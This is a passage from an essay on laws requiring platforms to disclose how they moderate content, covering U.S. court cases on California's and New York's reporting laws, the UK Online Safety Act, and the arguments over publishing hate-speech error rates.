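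In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court left largely unresolved whether states can require platforms to explain individual removals. Laws in Florida and Texas had imposed this requirement and restricted how platforms moderate. The Court treated a platform's selection of posts for a feed as expression that the First Amendment can protect. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the services and activities the laws might cover. It also told them to ask whether the required explanations would burden each service's expression too much. An American version of Article 17 might therefore be constitutional for some kinds of service but not others.

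Two similar state laws have since fared very differently. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech. California's attorney general argued that this was factual and uncontroversial commercial information. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. Judge Milan Smith's opinion found that the reports probably compelled non-commercial speech, so the law had to meet a much stricter test, which it was unlikely to pass. California later settled and accepted a permanent ban on enforcing those provisions, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York's “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*.

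New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to disclose how they deal with hate and report their progress. X sued, calling the reporting provisions a "carbon copy" of California's. In August 2026, Judge John Cronan dismissed the lawsuit and barred X from amending its complaint. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Cronan compared the required disclosures to calorie counts at Burger King, which the state can make the company disclose because they are facts, even though the company decides what to sell. Cronan reasoned that a moderation policy may likewise reflect a company's opinions, but what the policy contains is a fact.

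The comparison fits some disclosures better than others. A laboratory can measure calories without deciding what counts as food, but a company that must report whether and how it defines hate speech may have to take a public position on a political dispute. The reporting requirement also puts pressure on a company without a hate speech category to create one.

An older New York law requires social networks to publish a policy on "hateful conduct" and give users a way to report it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered a challenge to the law in 2025. It decided that the law's constitutionality depended on its meaning and referred three questions to the state's highest court. One was whether a network complies if its policy never mentions hateful conduct as the law defines it (Mann and Polster, 2026, *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*). If a general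 policy is enough, the law compels very little speech but also gives users little information about how the network handles hate.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) relies more on a regulator, Ofcom, than on public records of individual decisions. Services must explain in their terms of service what kind of technology they use to proactively find illegal content, when they use it and how it works. Users can complain if that technology removes their post in a way the terms don't describe. Ofcom can demand information from companies, including how their algorithms work, and can require certain large services to publish annual transparency reports on subjects it chooses. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

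Ofcom could use these powers to ask for error rates by group. But the Act creates no equivalent of the EU's public database, so researchers who want to count automated removals depend on what Ofcom requests and publishes.

### The arguments over mandatory disclosure

One argument for mandatory disclosure is that a company can end voluntary disclosure whenever the results become embarrassing. If every vendor had to publish comparable test results, an open company like Jigsaw would be less likely to attract more criticism than its secretive rivals, and users and advertisers could choose between services based on evidence. After the Ninth Circuit's decision, a critic quoted in Gazetteer SF's *X court win guts California’s modest attempt to curb hate speech, disinformation* found it hard to see how anyone could remedy platforms' lack of transparency if even California's requirements were unconstitutional.

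The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, filed a brief supporting X against California. FIRE (2024) argued that the First Amendment treats compelled speech like censorship, and that the required reports were controversial and unreasonably burdensome. The law professor Eric Goldman filed a brief supporting the platforms in *Moody*, which addressed mandatory transparency about editorial decisions.

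Disclosure can also let officials influence moderation without ordering a removal. A state attorney general who receives regular reports on hate speech can threaten a company over supposed inaccuracies when the real complaint is that it leaves up too much. New York's fines can reach $15,000 per violation per day, or about $5.5 million over a year for a single violation. A cautious company might remove more borderline posts to make its next report look better. An official with different politics could use the same reports to press the company to remove less.

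Explaining individual removals is also a real burden, but platforms in the EU have produced billions of statements of reasons, largely by making them generic. Companies don't usually mention that a stricter duty to explain every removal might lead them to have language models write longer notices, which could be more persuasive without being more accurate about why the content was removed.

A duty to publish error rates would avoid some of these problems. The platform could measure errors against its own definition of hate speech, so it wouldn't have to adopt the government's. Publishing the rates of both wrongful removals and missed hate speech would make it harder for officials to press the platform to reduce one while ignoring the resulting rise in the other. Independent auditors could check the sample and the labelling method. If a regulator instead rechecked every label, it would be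 deciding for itself which posts were hateful.

An American court could still strike down such a rule if the judge saw even the platform's own labels as contested opinions. The free speech objection seems weaker for vendors. A company that sells a classifier to thousands of sites isn't choosing what appears on its own service, and its test results describe how well a commercial product performs. Yet neither the EU's platform rules nor the state laws that X challenged require vendors to share those results with their customers.
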